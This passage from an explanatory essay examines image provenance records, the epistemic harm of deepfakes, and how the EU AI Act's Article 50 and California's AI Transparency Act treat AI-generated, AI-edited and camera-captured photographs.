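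$$\frac{P(\text{generated}\mid\text{no record})}{P(\text{captured}\mid\text{no record})}=\frac{P(\text{generated})}{P(\text{captured})}\times\frac{1-gs}{1-cs}.$$

A missing record is a weak sign that a picture is real when generators sign a larger share of their images than cameras do, but a sign that it is generated when cameras sign the larger share. The table keeps $g$ at 60%.

| Captured images with records | Records that survive sharing | Images showing no record | Share of these that are generated |
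|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 925 | 26.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 750 | 16% |
| 90% | 30% | 757 | 32.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 190 | 63% |

Signing more photographs makes little difference while platforms discard most records. If nearly every camera signed its photographs and every record survived, Google's division would become very informative, since 63% of the images without proof would be generated. But the images without proof would also include 70 real photographs, and people would have a fairly good reason to doubt each one.

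### What a missing record costs

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis explains why convincing fakes do harm even to people they never fool. A recording carries information about an event if it makes the event more probable, and it carries less if somebody could easily have produced the same recording without the event. Fallis builds on the work of Brian Skyrms, who measures the information that a signal $R$ carries in favour of a state $S$ as

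$$\log_2\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(S)}.$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a street flooded last night. If it did, there is an 80% chance that someone will post a convincing picture of the flood. If it didn't, the chance of a convincing picture used to be 1%, because someone would have had to fake it by hand. Seeing the picture therefore raised the probability of a flood to 90%, which is 3.2 bits of information. If image generators raise the chance of a fake to 20%, seeing the picture raises the probability of a flood to only 31%, or 1.6 bits. Even a resident's genuine photograph then gives a stranger about half as much information as before.

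A record can restore some of what the photograph has lost, because a forger will find it hard to get a camera's signature on a generated image of a flood. If the platform discards the record, the photograph is again one of the 925 pictures with no record. Learning that a picture has no record raises the chance that a camera captured it from 70% to 73.4%, a gain of only 0.07 bits by the same measure.

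Regina Rini describes a wider harm in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020). She argues that recordings support our practice of believing what other people tell us. They correct particular mistakes and lies, as when a video contradicts a policeman's report. They also help when nobody consults them, because a witness who knows that a recording might turn up has a reason to be accurate. Fakes weaken that reason, because a policeman who expects the public to dismiss a real video as AI has less to fear from it, even if nobody ever makes a fake of him.

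The risk to him also depends on where the dispute takes place. A court can order the original file, and a newspaper can ask the photographer for it, so a record may still constrain him there after Instagram has deleted that record from the public copy. People arguing online have only the public copy. The deletion is a serious loss because many accusations never reach a court or a newspaper.

### The European rule

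Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can read and to give people a way to detect the mark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the article takes effect. Systems already on the market had a few more months to comply with the marking requirement. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 December that technical marking of text, images, audio and video was starting that day.

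A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice that the European Commission announced on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects it to become an important reference point. Companies that don't follow it must show that their own methods are equally adequate.

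EU law requires much less than a Content Credential can contain. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), companies don't have to keep a history of the file, and their detection tools only need to report whether AI generated or manipulated the content. A company could comply and still give viewers the same yes-or-no answer that failed photographers on Meta's platforms. Ordinary metadata is enough only in a few narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the car, so a phone maker would probably need a watermark too.

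The line between captured and generated images comes mainly from two exceptions. Companies don't have to mark the output if the AI only assists with "standard editing", or if it doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Plain recordings are outside the rule. The Commission's guidelines list examples but aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The table matches several pictures to the nearest example.

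| Picture | Nearest example in the guidelines | Does the company have to mark it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, speck removed by a generative tool | Removing dust spots caused by a dirty lens or sensor | No |
| Sofa at dusk, merged from many frames | Noise reduction, lightening | No |
| Two boys smiling, faces from different moments | Composite that modifies the representation of persons or events | Probably |
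| Old black-and-white photograph, coloured by AI | Converting black and white to colour | No |
| Garden, tree removed with a clone brush | None, because no AI was involved | No |

The rule handles the speck correctly, unlike Meta's first label. It also handles the two boys better than IPTC's vocabulary does, because it depends on whether the composite misrepresents people or events, not on whether the tool was generative. Recording only "Composite of captured elements" may therefore not be enough when a phone swaps faces automatically, at least if AI chose and blended the faces.

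The exemption for photographs coloured by software is more doubtful. The maker of such a picture doesn't have to mark it. The Commission evidently thinks that colouring doesn't usually change a picture's meaning, which is true of most family albums but not of cases where the colour is in dispute. If a lawyer wants to show that a dress was red, and software guessed the red from other dresses, the picture is no evidence that it was.

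AI zoom is harder to classify. According to the guidelines, standard editing "does not involve generating new content", which seems to exclude a diffusion model that fills in missing detail. But the exempt edits include sharpening and even "pixel filling" for "enhanced clarity", and a phone maker could describe AI zoom in those words.

The exception for changes that aren't substantial depends on the result, and the guidelines apply it to each picture separately. The same model on Bhutani's phone made a distant sign legible without changing its meaning, but turned the words on a can into gibberish. To apply the exception correctly, the phone would need information about what was really on the can, and the model fills in detail because that information is missing. The only safe policy is to mark every picture that has been through the model, as Google already does.

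An ordinary merged night photograph raises no such problem, because averaging frames is either plain recording or noise reduction. The exception is a picture whose brightness matters. The Commission's list of changes that need a mark includes "extreme lightening" if it alters the meaning. For example, a brightened picture of an unlit road could help convict a driver who said he couldn't see the pedestrian. Brightening a picture of a midnight garden party would mislead nobody, but a phone maker that uses AI to brighten pictures can't know which kind its customer will take.

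In each of these cases the legal test is close to the difference test, except that it concerns meaning instead of visible detail. That suits a rule against deception but is less suitable for evidence, because people often don't know which detail will matter until long after the phone has saved the file.

Article 50 does not require platforms that only pass on other people's pictures to keep the marks, though the European Commission encourages them to. Private individuals don't have to label what they post either. But a newspaper that publishes a deepfake, meaning AI content that could pass for a real person, place or event, must disclose it.

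### California's rule for cameras and platforms

California's AI Transparency Act covers more of an image's path to its viewers. It took effect on 2 August 2026. An October 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, had postponed it from January and added duties for platforms and camera makers. Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images their systems create. The disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, and when the image was created.

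The act defines a generative system as one that can produce synthetic content emulating its training data, which describes a diffusion zoom quite well. Whether such a zoom "creates" the picture is less clear. Companies must offer users a visible label for images that a system has "created or altered", but the compulsory hidden disclosure is for images it has "created". A picture that began as a blurred crop from the sensor sounds more like an altered image, in which case the company could leave out the hidden disclosure. Yet that disclosure must name the system that "created or altered" the content, so a court could read the provision either way.

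From 1 January 2028, the act also requires makers of new phones and cameras to embed a hidden disclosure in captured content by default, and to let buyers turn it off. The disclosure must contain the manufacturer's name, the name and version of the device, and the date and time. It doesn't have to mention processing, so a merged night photograph, a picture with swapped faces and an AI zoom at 100x could all have the same disclosure and satisfy the law.

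Manufacturers will probably do better than that, because the act requires them to follow widely adopted specifications. If they choose C2PA's, each new photograph will need a source value as well. The quality of the information would then depend on a vocabulary that lawmakers didn't write and that doesn't clearly separate generative from non-generative enhancement.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for records that follow recognised standards, let users inspect them, and disclose when a record reliably indicates that AI generated or "substantially altered" a picture or that a camera captured it. They must not knowingly strip the records if they can technically avoid it. The act doesn't define a substantial alteration. A picture taken with AI zoom could easily qualify as both captured and substantially altered, so a platform that shows only one description would mislead people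 about how the picture was made.

The ban on stripping records may do more than any of the duties on generators. In the example of 1,000 images, keeping every record would reduce the share of generated images among those without one from 26.6% to 16%. But the camera rule would raise that share as new phones replace old ones. If 90% of real photographs eventually had records, a picture without one would be more likely generated than not. The 70 real photographs without records would include some from people with old phones and some from people who had switched the disclosure off because they were photographing the police.
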